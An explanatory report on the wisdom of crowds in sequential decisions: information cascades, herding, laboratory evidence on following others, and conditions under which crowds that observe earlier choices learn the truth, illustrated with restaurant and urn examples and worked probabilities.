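# Wisdom of crowds in sequential decision making: how a designer can use social information while keeping each individual's choice rational

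## People who choose in turn, and a designer who sees the record

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many people's combined judgment to be more accurate than most of their individual judgments. In sequential decision making, people act one after another, and later ones can learn from earlier ones, as when diners pick a restaurant or drivers pick a route. Such a crowd often learns much less than its members could have taught one another, even when every member reasons correctly. Economists began to model this problem in earnest in the early 1990s. In the 2010s, a line of research took shape on how someone who holds the whole record of past choices could address the problem by deciding what each newcomer gets to know. Researchers call this party the planner, the principal or the platform, and this report uses "designer" for all three.

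### Independent judgments

The usual example of a wise crowd is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787. He reported a middle guess of 1,207 pounds and an actual weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from Galton's working papers that the correct figures were 1,208 and 1,197, an error of 11 pounds, which is still within 1%. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

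Most crowds do worse than that. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, put 1,000 questions from 50 fields to nearly 2,000 people. On average, the crowd's answer to a question ranked at about the 65th percentile of the individual answers, better than a typical member's answer but well short of the best.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows how a majority can be more accurate than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters' successes are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and tends to one. If each person is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time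 and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. Among 101 voters, the number of correct votes averages 60.6 with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls roughly two standard deviations below average.

All of this depends on people judging independently. If the first of the 101 voters decides alone and the other 100 copy him, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than one person. Secret ballots only partly solve this, because people who never influence each other may still have heard the same misleading witness. Galton's contest came close to full independence. The competitors wrote their guesses on separate cards, and he remarked that no oratory had swayed them.

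People who choose in turn and see earlier choices lose this independence directly. Frey and van de Rijt (2020) measured the loss in a laboratory in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. Groups of 10 to 14 participants answered 30 two-choice questions, according to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020). In one condition, participants saw a tally of earlier answers; in the other, they did not. Seeing the tally made individual answers more accurate but majority answers less accurate. The paper's appendix gives results for the 25 questions that people on their own mostly got right. Over eight sessions, independent voters produced 179 correct majorities out of 200, and voters who saw the tally produced 160. In the worst session, the figures were 24 and 17 out of 25. When Frey and van de Rijt ran groups of 100 online, the effect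 of early mistakes faded on easy questions but lasted to the end on hard ones.

Independence helps a crowd that already leans towards the right answer, but on the few questions that most people got wrong on their own, the online groups of 100 reached a correct majority more often with the tally (30% of the time) than without it (9%).

Copying a predecessor can make individual answers better but the vote worse, because the copier gains from the predecessor's knowledge and adds none of their own to the tally. In most sequential choices, though, nobody counts votes. A diner wants a good meal, and earlier diners matter for how much evidence they leave later ones.

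### Seeing choices and seeing outcomes

They can leave two kinds of evidence, and the literature has grown up around two basic situations accordingly.

Sometimes people choose in turn, and each has a private signal, meaning evidence that only they see, and can observe what earlier people chose. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of a hundred people arriving one by one at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They hardly know either restaurant, but A is a 51% favourite to be the better one, and each person has also had a tip. A newcomer sees where earlier arrivals sat but does not know what tips they had. If A is already busy, she may sensibly choose it despite a tip for B. The next person then cannot learn about her tip, so the group's evidence fails to accumulate. The extreme case is an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992),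 in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, defined as the point at which it is best to follow one's predecessors whatever one's own information.

In the other situation nobody has a private signal, but every choice produces an outcome from which others could learn. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, model the designer's problem in this situation, which they distinguish from the work on cascades by its lack of private signals. For example, an established restaurant is known to be decent, and an unpromising new one has opened next door. Each diner who goes to the established restaurant confirms that it is decent. The new one might be excellent, but nobody wants to be the first to eat there, so there is no evidence of how good it is. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, makes the general point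 that an option that looks inferior on the information so far, however thin, may stay untried forever.

Both failures are externalities, because each person ignores how their choice affects what later people can know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), distinguishes the problem of aggregating information people already have from that of generating new information.

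The difference between choices and outcomes affects which mistakes a designer can correct. A choice reflects what the chooser believed beforehand. It can carry evidence about both restaurants, since a diner who walks past B had some reason to prefer A, but that evidence is only as good as the diner's own information. An outcome depends on the option itself, so the meal at A tastes the same whether the diner chose A on excellent advice or by tossing a coin. But that meal reveals nothing about B unless the two restaurants have something in common, such as an owner. Outcomes can therefore correct a crowd's mistaken beliefs about the option it uses, but do little to correct its beliefs about the one it avoids. Real platforms usually display both choices and outcomes, such as a count of visitors next to an average rating. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress in the survey that even people who see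 both can settle on the worse option for good.

### How people update their beliefs

Nearly all of the theory assumes that people handle evidence correctly, by a standard with two parts. The first is a common prior. A prior is the probability distribution that describes someone's beliefs about the unknown quantities before seeing any evidence, and it is common when everyone, including the designer, starts with the same one. In Banerjee's example, the common prior gives a 51% probability that A is the better restaurant and a 49% probability that B is.

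The second ingredient is Bayesian updating, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is better, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is better. Suppose a tip names the better restaurant 70% of the time. A tip for B then has probability 0.3 if A is better and 0.7 if B is better, so its likelihood ratio is 3/7. A diner who gets this tip multiplies her odds on A by 3/7, which takes them from 51:49 to 153:343 and lowers her probability that A is better from 51% to about 31%. If she then gets an independent, equally reliable tip for A, she multiplies her odds by 7/3 and returns to 51:49. Such tips cancel one for one, so only the difference between the number of tips for A and the number for B matters.

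She can apply the same rule to other people's choices by asking how likely each choice would have been under each hypothesis, given what the chooser knew. If the man ahead of her would have followed his tip whatever it was, his walking into A is as informative as the tip itself. If he would have walked into A regardless of his tip, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should ignore his choice.

### One person's payoff and everybody's

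Exploration means trying an option in order to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing what currently looks best. A single decision-maker who faces the same options many times has a reason to explore early, because they can use what they learn in later choices. In the standard model, each person makes one choice, receives one payoff and never returns. These one-time users have no such reason to explore, so they will turn down any recommendation that looks inferior under their own prior. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) starts from this contrast. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies people who make several choices each. With as few as two choices, a person can have a selfish reason to use the first as an experiment.

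A numerical example shows how much the two points of view can differ. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) uses two options whose payoffs are unknown but fixed, so everyone who takes the same option gets the same payoff. Option 1 is equally likely to pay any amount between 0 and 1, so its average payoff is 0.5. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff is 0.4. Suppose there are 1,000 people. The first takes option 1, which happens to pay 0.6.

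If the second person knows this, she takes option 1, because it gives her 0.6 for certain and option 2 gives 0.4 on average. Trying option 2 would lower her expected payoff by 0.2. It would also give each of the 998 people after her a 40% chance of getting 1 instead of 0.6, which raises their expected payoffs by 0.16 each, or almost 160 in total. She receives none of that gain, so she has no reason to try option 2, but the designer adds up everybody's payoffs and would want her to try it.

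Kremer and colleagues assume that the designer wants the largest sum, but many designers are companies, which may have other goals. They defend the assumption for the travel site TripAdvisor. It earned its money from advertising, so its income depended on the number of visitors, and they reason that a site draws the most visitors when the average visitor does well. The argument is weaker for a site that takes money from the businesses it ranks.

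Two benchmarks measure how well a designer does. Regret is the total payoff lost, over all people, compared with always choosing the best option. With two options whose average payoffs are μ₁ and μ₂, and with T people who receive r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, Slivkins writes it as

regret = T × max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where E stands for the expected value. If option 2 would in fact have paid 1 and all 1,000 people take 0.6 from option 1, regret is 400. A common minimum demand is that regret grow more slowly than T, so that the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

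The other benchmark, the first best, is the outcome a designer could reach by ordering people what to choose. It is less demanding because the designer still has to find out which option is better. In the example, the designer would send the first person to option 2. With probability 0.4, that person gets 1, the highest possible reward, and the search ends with no regret. Otherwise, that person has given up option 1's average reward of 0.5, and everybody else takes option 1. Expected regret is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the whole population of 1,000. Without orders, the first person would take option 1, which looks better to him.

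A designer who can only talk to people needs them to agree to follow the advice. Commitment means that the designer announces a policy in advance and cannot depart from it. The policy is a rule that assigns a message for the next person to every possible record of past choices and payoffs. The message "take option 2" may be good news about option 2, bad news about option 1 or a request to experiment, and people need to know the rule to judge how likely each of these is. Without commitment, the designer would be tempted to promise everyone the best-looking option and then add extra experiments without saying so, and people who foresaw this would discount the advice.

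A recommendation is incentive-compatible if a person who knows the policy expects to do at least as well by following it as by choosing anything else. Written out, the condition for every alternative option a is

E[payoff of the recommended option − payoff of a | recommendation, policy, place in line] ≥ 0

on the understanding that everybody earlier in line did as the designer recommended. Because the inequality is weak, the definition counts on people to comply when they are indifferent. It also promises a good choice only in expectation, given what the person knows, and some people who follow such advice will get less than they would have got by ignoring it.

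"Take option 2" fails this test for somebody who has seen option 1 yield 0.6. It may pass for somebody who knows only the rule and has seen no results. The designer therefore has an advantage, because the designer sees everybody's results and each newcomer sees none. Revealing every result would give up that advantage, and revealing nothing would waste it, because everyone would then take whichever option looked better at the start. The navigation service Waze operates between these extremes. Kremer and colleagues report that its president and cofounder admitted that Waze sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about that route. Waze has to limit how often it does this so that drivers keep following its recommendations.

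## How rational imitation stops information from accumulating

Diners who can see only which restaurant earlier diners chose may stop learning from one another after two choices, even if they all reason correctly and want only a good meal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this with a simple model in their 1992 paper. Restaurants A and B are equally likely to be the better one. People arrive in a fixed order and choose once each. Before choosing, each person gets a private signal that points to the better restaurant with probability p, which is above one half. The signals are independent given which restaurant is better. Everybody sees all earlier choices but not the earlier signals or how the meals turned out. In the paper, people adopt or reject a new practice, but the same arithmetic applies to any choice between two options.

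### Why a lead of two is enough

With p = 0.7, the same accuracy as the diner's tips earlier, each signal again multiplies the odds on A by 7/3 or 3/7, but the odds now start at 1:1.

The first person follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she goes to A. If the second person's signal also favours A, he goes there too. If it favours B, the two signals cancel, the odds return to 1:1 and he is indifferent. If we assume for now that an indifferent person follows their own signal, his choice also reveals his signal.

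If the first two people chose differently, the third is in the same position as the first. If both went to A, she knows of two signals for A, and the odds are 49:9, or about 84% in favour of A. A signal of her own for B would lower the odds to 7:3, which still favours A. She goes to A whatever her signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 49:9 and also goes to A whatever his signal. Everyone after him does the same, a pattern called an information cascade.

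This argument holds for any p above 1/2. Two matching signals make the odds p²:(1−p)², and one contrary signal reduces them to p:(1−p), which is still above 1:1.

The fiftieth person, who sees 49 people at A, has no better evidence for A than the third person had. Private signals still affect people's confidence. In the cascade, someone whose signal favours B is 70% sure of A, and someone whose signal favours A is about 93% sure. But both choose the same door, so their choices don't reveal this difference.

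### How often the whole crowd is wrong

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from taking people two at a time. Both signals in a pair are wrong with probability (1−p)², which starts a wrong cascade. Both are right with probability p², which starts a correct one. With probability 2p(1−p) they differ, and the next pair starts afresh. If W is the probability that the crowd ends in a wrong cascade, then

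W = (1−p)² + 2p(1−p)W

and therefore

W = (1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²)

This is 15.5% at p = 0.7 and 30.8% at p = 0.6. An outsider who saw the first two matching choices should assign the same probability to the cascade being wrong, so the people in it are not deceived about how reliable it is, but they have no way to make it more reliable.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch made a different assumption about ties, that an indifferent person tosses a coin. Two people at A may then mean two signals for A, or one signal for A and a coin that came down the same way. The third person still follows them, on weaker evidence. The chance of a wrong cascade becomes

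(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²))

which is 24.7% at p = 0.7 and 36.8% at p = 0.6.

| Accuracy of each signal | One person alone is wrong | Wrong cascade, if indifferent people follow their signal | Wrong cascade, if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Every figure in the last two columns is lower than the one for a person alone, so imitation helps the individual. But a large crowd does much worse than it could if it used everything its members know. If indifferent people follow their signals, a cascade at p = 0.6 starts after 3.8 people on average, and everyone's later information is wasted. The crowd ends up right 69% of the time, whether it has ten members or a million. A majority vote among five independent people would be right 68% of the time, and a much larger vote would almost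 always be right.

Cascades also start quickly under the coin-toss rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that ten people choose without starting one is below 0.1%. They also show that a cascade eventually starts in a much wider class of models, in which the payoff and the signal can each take any finite number of values. If people kept using their own signals, their choices would eventually make those who came later nearly certain of the truth. One more signal could not outweigh that, so the next person would ignore hers. This argument works only if there is a limit on how strong a single signal can be.

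Giving the first person better information can make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone but the first person has an accuracy of 0.70, and everybody knows everyone's accuracy. If the first person's accuracy is 0.71, the second person defers to her even when his own signal conflicts with her choice, and so does everyone after him, so the group is right 71% of the time. If her accuracy is 0.69, the second person follows his own signal instead, his choice reveals that signal to the others, and the group ends up right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed person usually goes first, since she gains least from waiting to see what others do.

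### The cost falls on those behind

Each of these people chooses rationally. At p = 0.7, if the third person has a signal for B, going to B would give everyone behind her another signal, but it would lower her own chance of the better meal from 70% to 30%.

*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) models people who choose between a high and a low action and take the low one when indifferent. In an example with three people, each has a signal that is right 90% of the time. If the second person cannot see the first person's choice, both act on their own signals. The third person sees both choices, so she effectively has three signals and is right 97.2% of the time. If the second person can see the first person's choice, he chooses low whenever the first did, regardless of his own signal. The third person cannot infer his signal in those cases, and her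 overall accuracy drops to 93.6%. The second person is right 90% of the time either way, so seeing the first person's choice does not make him more accurate, but it lowers the third person's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

Banerjee called this the "herd externality", and in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* he used the two restaurants to show how bad it can get. Of 100 people, 99 have tips for B, but the one with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels hers, which leaves the original 51% chance that A is better, so he goes to A, and so do the other 98.

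The example also shows that knowing slightly more at the outset can make the crowd less accurate. With odds of 51:49 in favor of A, a single tip for A at the start is enough for a cascade on A, whereas a cascade on B takes a lead of two tips. If tips are right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on A with probability 38% when B is better, and on B with probability only 11% when A is better. Overall, it is wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 15.5% if the odds were even and indifferent people followed their tips.

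In Banerjee's main model, unlike the restaurant example, people choose from a continuous range of options, exactly one of which pays anything. Each person has some chance of receiving a signal that points to one option, and the signal is either right or completely random. Later people see what earlier ones chose but not whether they had a signal. A person whose signal matches an earlier choice always follows it, because two random signals would practically never land on the same wrong option. But if the first two people choose the same option, and it isn't the one that uninformed people pick by convention, the third joins them even if her own signal points elsewhere. The first person must have had a signal, and the second is more likely to have chosen the same option if that signal was right.

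If nobody could see anyone else's choice, a large enough population would be practically certain to include someone who found the paying option. When people can see each other's choices, the probability that nobody ever finds it stays above some fixed positive level, however large the population is. Banerjee chose his tie-breaking rules to minimize herding, so they cannot be the cause of this result. He also found that people who didn't yet know their places in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

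A wide range of options does not normally cause this problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when the range of actions is continuous. If a choice close to the correct one earns almost the same reward, people adjust their choices slightly in response to their own signals, and others can infer the signals from those adjustments. In Banerjee's model, a choice that is close but wrong earns no reward, so nobody has a reason to make a small adjustment.

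### Cascades, herds and a little news

A herd is a run of identical choices that never ends. Every cascade in the simple model produces one, but a herd can also form among people who still use their own signals. Suppose a few of the diners are food critics whose signals are right 95% of the time. At odds of 49:9 on A, an ordinary diner with a signal for B still goes to A, but a critic with a signal for B multiplies the odds by 1/19 and goes to B. The line is therefore not yet in a cascade, but everybody will still go to A if no critic with a signal for B comes along.

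The two cases look identical to someone watching the door, but later people can learn different things from them. Another person at A is no evidence during a cascade, but is weak evidence for A in the example with critics, because a critic might have gone to B instead. One person going to B is strong evidence for B, since only someone with a strong signal would choose it after a run of people chose A. Noguchi and colleagues show that this can make it better for everyone to see all earlier choices, if strong signals are common enough.

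Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a newspaper publishes a review that favours B and is as reliable as one private signal of accuracy 0.7. The review cuts the odds on A from 49:9 to 7:3. The next diner with a signal for B is then indifferent and follows that signal, so choices reveal signals again. The review alone does not send people to B, but the crowd now has about a 59% chance of settling there if B is better. If A is better and the review is wrong, that chance is less than 5%.

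Under the coin-toss rule, even weaker news can break a cascade, because people know that one of the two choices that started it may have been decided by a coin toss. At p = 0.7, a review that is only 57% accurate is enough for diners to use their own signals again. The number of people who have already joined the cascade makes no difference, because their choices added no information.

This fragility sets cascades apart from other causes of conformity. Where people punish deviants, enjoy fitting in or need to use the same technology as their neighbours, each new adopter makes the shared behaviour harder to change. Bikhchandani and colleagues regard the fragility of cascades as the best explanation for sudden swings in mass behaviour. They calculate that, at p = 0.75 and with no public news, the crowd is in a correct cascade by the thousandth person with probability 0.81. An average of one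 public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

News that arrives before anyone has chosen is less reliably useful. It can tilt the odds just enough for early people to ignore their own signals, as the 51% prior does in Banerjee's restaurant example, leaving some people worse off than they would have been without it. News that arrives after a cascade has started doesn't carry this risk, because people's choices have already stopped revealing their signals.

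The historical examples in the 1992 paper are suggestive at best. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The rapid reversal is consistent with new information breaking a cascade, but it is equally consistent with people trying the corn and disliking it, without any cascade. Field data rarely include what people privately knew when they chose, so it is hard to tell whether they ignored their own information.

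### Cascades in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter supplies the private signals and so knows what each person knew. Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first such experiment on cascades, using two urns. One held two balls marked a and one marked b, and the other held one a and two b. The experimenter picked an urn at random. Six people in turn each drew a ball privately, put it back and publicly guessed the urn, earning money if they were correct. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn. The theory predicts that a cascade starts once one urn leads by two guesses, and that one cascade in five is wrong. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible.

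But a run of identical guesses does not prove that people are ignoring their signals, since the signals may simply agree. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore also asked participants about their beliefs and used signals that varied continuously in strength. The two explanations can be told apart when a person's signal conflicts with the earlier choices.

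Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments in which participants guessed in turn, each seeing a private draw and the earlier guesses. The same combination of draw and earlier guesses often came up many times, so he could count how often going against the draw would have paid. This count reflects how predecessors actually behaved and does not assume that they were rational. When going against their own draw was the more profitable choice, participants did so only 44% of the time. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, although any odds above 1:1 would have justified doing so. In the working-paper version, Weizsäcker (2008) estimated that participants earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

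Part of this result came from the method he used. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that he had estimated the signals' accuracy from the draws that happened to occur, although the participants had been told the true accuracy. With few repetitions, luck distorts such estimates. In four of the experimental treatments, the estimates even implied that the first person in line, who had seen no one else choose, should go against her own signal.

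Ziegelmeyer and colleagues restored the true probabilities and reanalysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, with about 95% of the data the same as Weizsäcker's. Participants now followed others in 60% of the cases where doing so raised their expected earnings, and followed their own signal in 92% of the cases where that was the better choice. Half of them gave up their own signal when the chance that it was wrong reached 61% (odds of about 1.6:1), compared with 68% in the original analysis. They earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned them. This is not comparable with the earlier figure of 53%, which must be a share of the full prize, since random guessing earns almost as much.

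People's reluctance to follow others remains after the correction, but it is much milder than first reported. It may also depend on how the experiment is run. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention a single experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the reluctance practically disappeared.

In a recent study with Anderson and Holt's urns, a substantial minority stuck to their own draw when the majority disagreed with it. Li, Cao and colleagues, in *Gender differences in the tendency to follow private information*, placed 105 students eighth in line, behind seven people whose guesses came from an earlier session. The students followed their own draw 97% of the time when the majority agreed with it and 34% of the time when the majority disagreed, men more often (43%) than women (26%). Li and colleagues count every choice to go against the majority as a departure from rationality.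 That is too strict, because the majority led by only one guess in a third of the conflicting rounds, and on the simple count they recommend, the student's own draw makes that a tie.

People do not always undervalue the choices of others. De Filippis and colleagues (2022), cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), found that people give their own signal too much weight only when it conflicts with what others have done. Duffy, Hopkins, Kornienko and Ma (2018) made participants choose between getting a private signal and seeing earlier guesses. Once there were two or more guesses, most participants were biased towards seeing them.

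People can also rely too heavily on others' choices. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people moved at a time and saw only the choices from earlier rounds. All four people in the second round had seen the same first-round choices, so their own choices partly repeated that evidence. Someone in the third round should have corrected for this repetition, which sometimes means going against a recent majority. Participants rarely did so, and on average they would have earned more by ignoring their predecessors.

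### What stubborn people do to a cascade

Someone who overvalues her own signal earns less, but others learn more from her choice. How much this changes the theory's prediction depends on the accuracy of the signals. At p = 0.7, a person who faces a lead of two and has a contrary signal sees odds of 7:3 that her signal is wrong. That is above the 2:1 at which Weizsäcker's average participant followed the others, so the cascade starts when the theory predicts. At p = 0.6 the odds are only 3:2, and the average participant would keep following her own signal until the lead was three. If later people took this into account when interpreting the choices, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 31% to 23%. With Anderson and Holt's urns, the odds are 2:1, which equals Weizsäcker's threshold and exceeds the one that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found.

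Averages hide the people who hold out longest, and these people matter most to the theory. Suppose that at p = 0.7 a third of those with a contrary signal always follow it. A true cascade then never forms, because every choice still depends a little on the chooser's own signal. After a lead of two for A, the next person chooses A with probability 0.90 if A is better and about 0.77 if B is better. Ten more people at A would raise the odds that A is better from about 5:1 to 27:1, whereas in the original model the odds would not change. If A were in fact the worse restaurant, some diners with contrary signals would still choose B, and each would reveal a full signal. The model would then predict that learning slows rather than stops.

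Even so, people learn less from others' choices than from the signals behind them. In each of 20 rounds, Agranov and colleagues gave every member of a group of four or eight a new private draw, which pointed to the correct urn 60% of the time, and asked everyone to guess the urn. When people saw everybody's draws and guesses, groups of eight did better than groups of four. When they saw only their own draws and everybody's guesses, the larger groups did no better, although their guesses were based on twice as many draws.

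## When a crowd that watches earlier choices finds the truth, and how fast

A wrong cascade lasts only if nobody can receive a private signal strong enough to break it, as when every signal is right 70% of the time. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, let signals differ in strength. Signals are bounded if their likelihood ratios never exceed some ceiling, such as 19:1. They are unbounded if there is some chance of a signal stronger than any given ratio in favour of A, and likewise for B, though no signal has to be conclusive.

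Their theorem applies when there are two options and everybody sees all earlier choices and wants the same thing. The probability that the person in position t chooses correctly tends to one as t grows if signals are unbounded, but not if they are bounded. Economists call this convergence asymptotic learning.

### Why the crowd's belief cannot stop short of the truth

The proof follows the public belief, which is the probability that A is better, as judged by an outsider who sees every choice but no signals. A Bayesian outsider can never expect her belief to rise or to fall, because she would already have adjusted it. A belief with this property is called a martingale, and because it stays between 0 and 1, it must eventually converge to some value.

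The crowd cannot become certain of the wrong answer. If A is better, the expected odds on B always equal their starting value. If the odds on B start at 1:1, the chance that they ever reach k:1 is therefore at most 1/k, and the chance that they grow without limit is zero.

With unbounded signals, the public belief cannot settle at an intermediate value either. Suppose it stayed near 90% for A. Some people would receive signals stronger than 9:1 for B and choose B, and this would happen more often if B were better. Each new choice would therefore be evidence and would move the belief by an amount that does not shrink, so the belief could not stay near 90%. It can therefore settle only on the truth.

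The choices settle down too. When somebody chooses B after a long run of people choosing A, the outsider infers that this person's signal outweighed all the earlier evidence, and her belief swings to B. Her belief can settle near certainty on A only if these swings eventually stop, after which everybody goes to A. In a 1996 version of the paper, Smith and Sørensen stressed that a herd must therefore form even where a cascade never does.

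When signals are bounded, learning can stop before the crowd is certain which restaurant is better. Suppose that one diner in ten is a food critic of the kind described earlier, whose signals are right 95% of the time (a ratio of 19:1). If the odds that A is better start at 49:9, each further person who chooses A multiplies them by about 1.10. After 14 more people choose A, the odds pass 19:1 and even the critics follow the crowd. Learning then stops, with a chance of about 4.6% that A is the worse restaurant.

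Suppose instead that each diner's signal is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better. The sign of the number is right 69% of the time, so a typical signal is about as good as one of the tips. But a signal of s multiplies the odds on A by e^(s/2), so an extreme signal is much stronger than a typical one. At public odds of 19:1 on A, a diner goes to B if her signal is below about −5.9. This happens about 70 times in 10,000 if B is better and 3 times in 10,000 if A is better, so her choice is still informative. The same is true at any other odds, because s can be any number.

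Nobody can observe the strength of the strongest possible signal. Lobel (2009), in *Social Networks*, calls the choice between the two assumptions partly a matter of interpretation and partly an empirical question.

### Seeing only some of the earlier choices

Most people see only what a few friends or neighbours chose, not the whole line. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, showed that unbounded signals still lead to asymptotic learning under a mild condition on who sees whom, called expanding observations. Lobel, a co-author, explains in his thesis that observations expand if no finite group is "excessively influential". A group is excessively influential if infinitely many later people each have at least some fixed positive probability of seeing nobody outside it.

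The condition is necessary because a fixed number of choices can carry only limited evidence. If everybody sees only the first ten people's choices, the millionth person knows no more than the eleventh. But the condition rules out very little. It holds when each person sees only the person just before them, or one earlier person picked at random. It holds even when people in odd and even positions never see each other's choices. Opinion leaders whom nearly everyone watches can slow learning, but they do not prevent it as long as people also see others.

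The proof uses an improvement principle rather than a public belief, because people no longer see a common record. Somebody who sees one predecessor can do as well as he did by copying him. With an unbounded signal she can do better, because her signal is sometimes strong enough to justify overruling him. As long as his chance of error stays above some positive level, her gain stays above some positive amount. Expanding observations ensure that these gains accumulate along ever longer chains of people, until the chance of error is close to zero.

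How fast the crowd learns depends on whom each person observes. Under Lobel's conditions on the signals, if each person sees the choice of the one just before, the chance of error falls at least as fast as a negative power of t, the person's position in line. If each person instead sees the choice of one random earlier person, the chance of error falls only logarithmically, because many people copy somebody near the start of the line.

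With bounded signals, crowds in most networks fail to find the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues found exceptions among networks in which chance determines who sees whom. In these exceptions, infinitely many people see only predecessors whose choices are not persuasive enough to override a private signal, so their own choices keep adding new evidence. Such people must become rarer along the line, or their mistakes would keep the error rate up. No such exception exists when everyone sees all earlier choices.

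When people see only some of the earlier choices, imitation can also make those choices more informative. In *Informative Imitation*, Antić and Pei (2026) study people who see how many of the last m people adopted a risky option, but not why. Some people know whether the option is profitable and others don't. If everyone is aware of the option from the start and m is at least two, a run of m adoptions is stronger evidence that the option is profitable when uninformed people are more likely to join in. Their imitation keeps runs going, so the m adoptions a newcomer sees are more likely to belong to a longer run that includes a larger number of informed people.

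### More than two possibilities, and differing tastes

With two possible states of the world, learning requires unbounded signals whatever people's preferences are. With more states, unboundedness is a demanding assumption, because it means a single signal could make a person almost sure of any one state. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a joint condition on signals and preferences called excludability. For any two options a and b, signals must be able to make a person almost certain that the true state is one where a is better rather than one where b is better, and vice versa.

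Suppose a dish is mild, medium or hot, coded 1, 2 and 3, and each diner's signal is normally distributed around the true level. A very low signal all but proves that the dish is mild, and a very high one that it is hot, but no signal can prove that it is medium. If everyone wants the dish unless it is mild, the crowd still learns whether to order it, because an extreme signal can almost prove either that the dish is mild or that it isn't.

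If everyone wants the dish only when it is medium, the crowd can get stuck. Suppose the signals have a standard deviation of 1 and the public belief is 45% mild, 10% medium and 45% hot. Even the signal most favourable to medium, exactly 2, raises its probability only to about 15%. A diner who needs a probability of 50% to order will refuse whatever her signal, and so will everybody after her, even if the dish is medium. The two cases have the same signals and differ only in the diners' tastes.

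Differences in taste cause another kind of failure, which Smith and Sørensen called confounded learning. Suppose some diners like lively restaurants and others like quiet ones, and nobody is sure which kind A is. At some public beliefs, the share of diners who go to A can be the same whether A is lively or quiet. Every diner still uses her own signal, but later diners learn nothing from the choices, and the public belief can settle there permanently.

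Lobel found that differences in taste also make asymptotic learning easier when everybody sees the full history, because somebody is usually close enough to indifference to act on a modest signal. If each person sees only one neighbour, these differences make learning harder. Copying a neighbour with different tastes may leave a person worse off than the neighbour was, so the improvement principle fails.

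### Filtered displays, garbled messages and random order

All the results so far assume that whether a person sees a choice does not depend on what the choice was. Shopping sites violate this assumption when they show purchases more often than decisions not to buy. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026), each earlier choice appears to a newcomer with a probability that depends on the option chosen. Newcomers know these probabilities and which predecessors are missing from the display.

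A missing entry can then be as informative as a visible one. If a site always shows purchases and never shows refusals, a newcomer can read every blank as a refusal. With two options, it is therefore enough for one of them to have a good chance of appearing. Let r be the larger of the two display probabilities for a given predecessor. Zhao's condition is that the product of (1 − r) over all predecessors tends to zero as the line grows, even after leaving out any fixed number of the earliest people. With two states and unbounded signals, the crowd learns if and only if this condition holds.

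Newcomers who see only totals can correct for the filter if it never changes. If the site shows 80% of purchases and 20% of refusals, and a newcomer sees 40 of each, she should infer about 50 purchases and 200 refusals.

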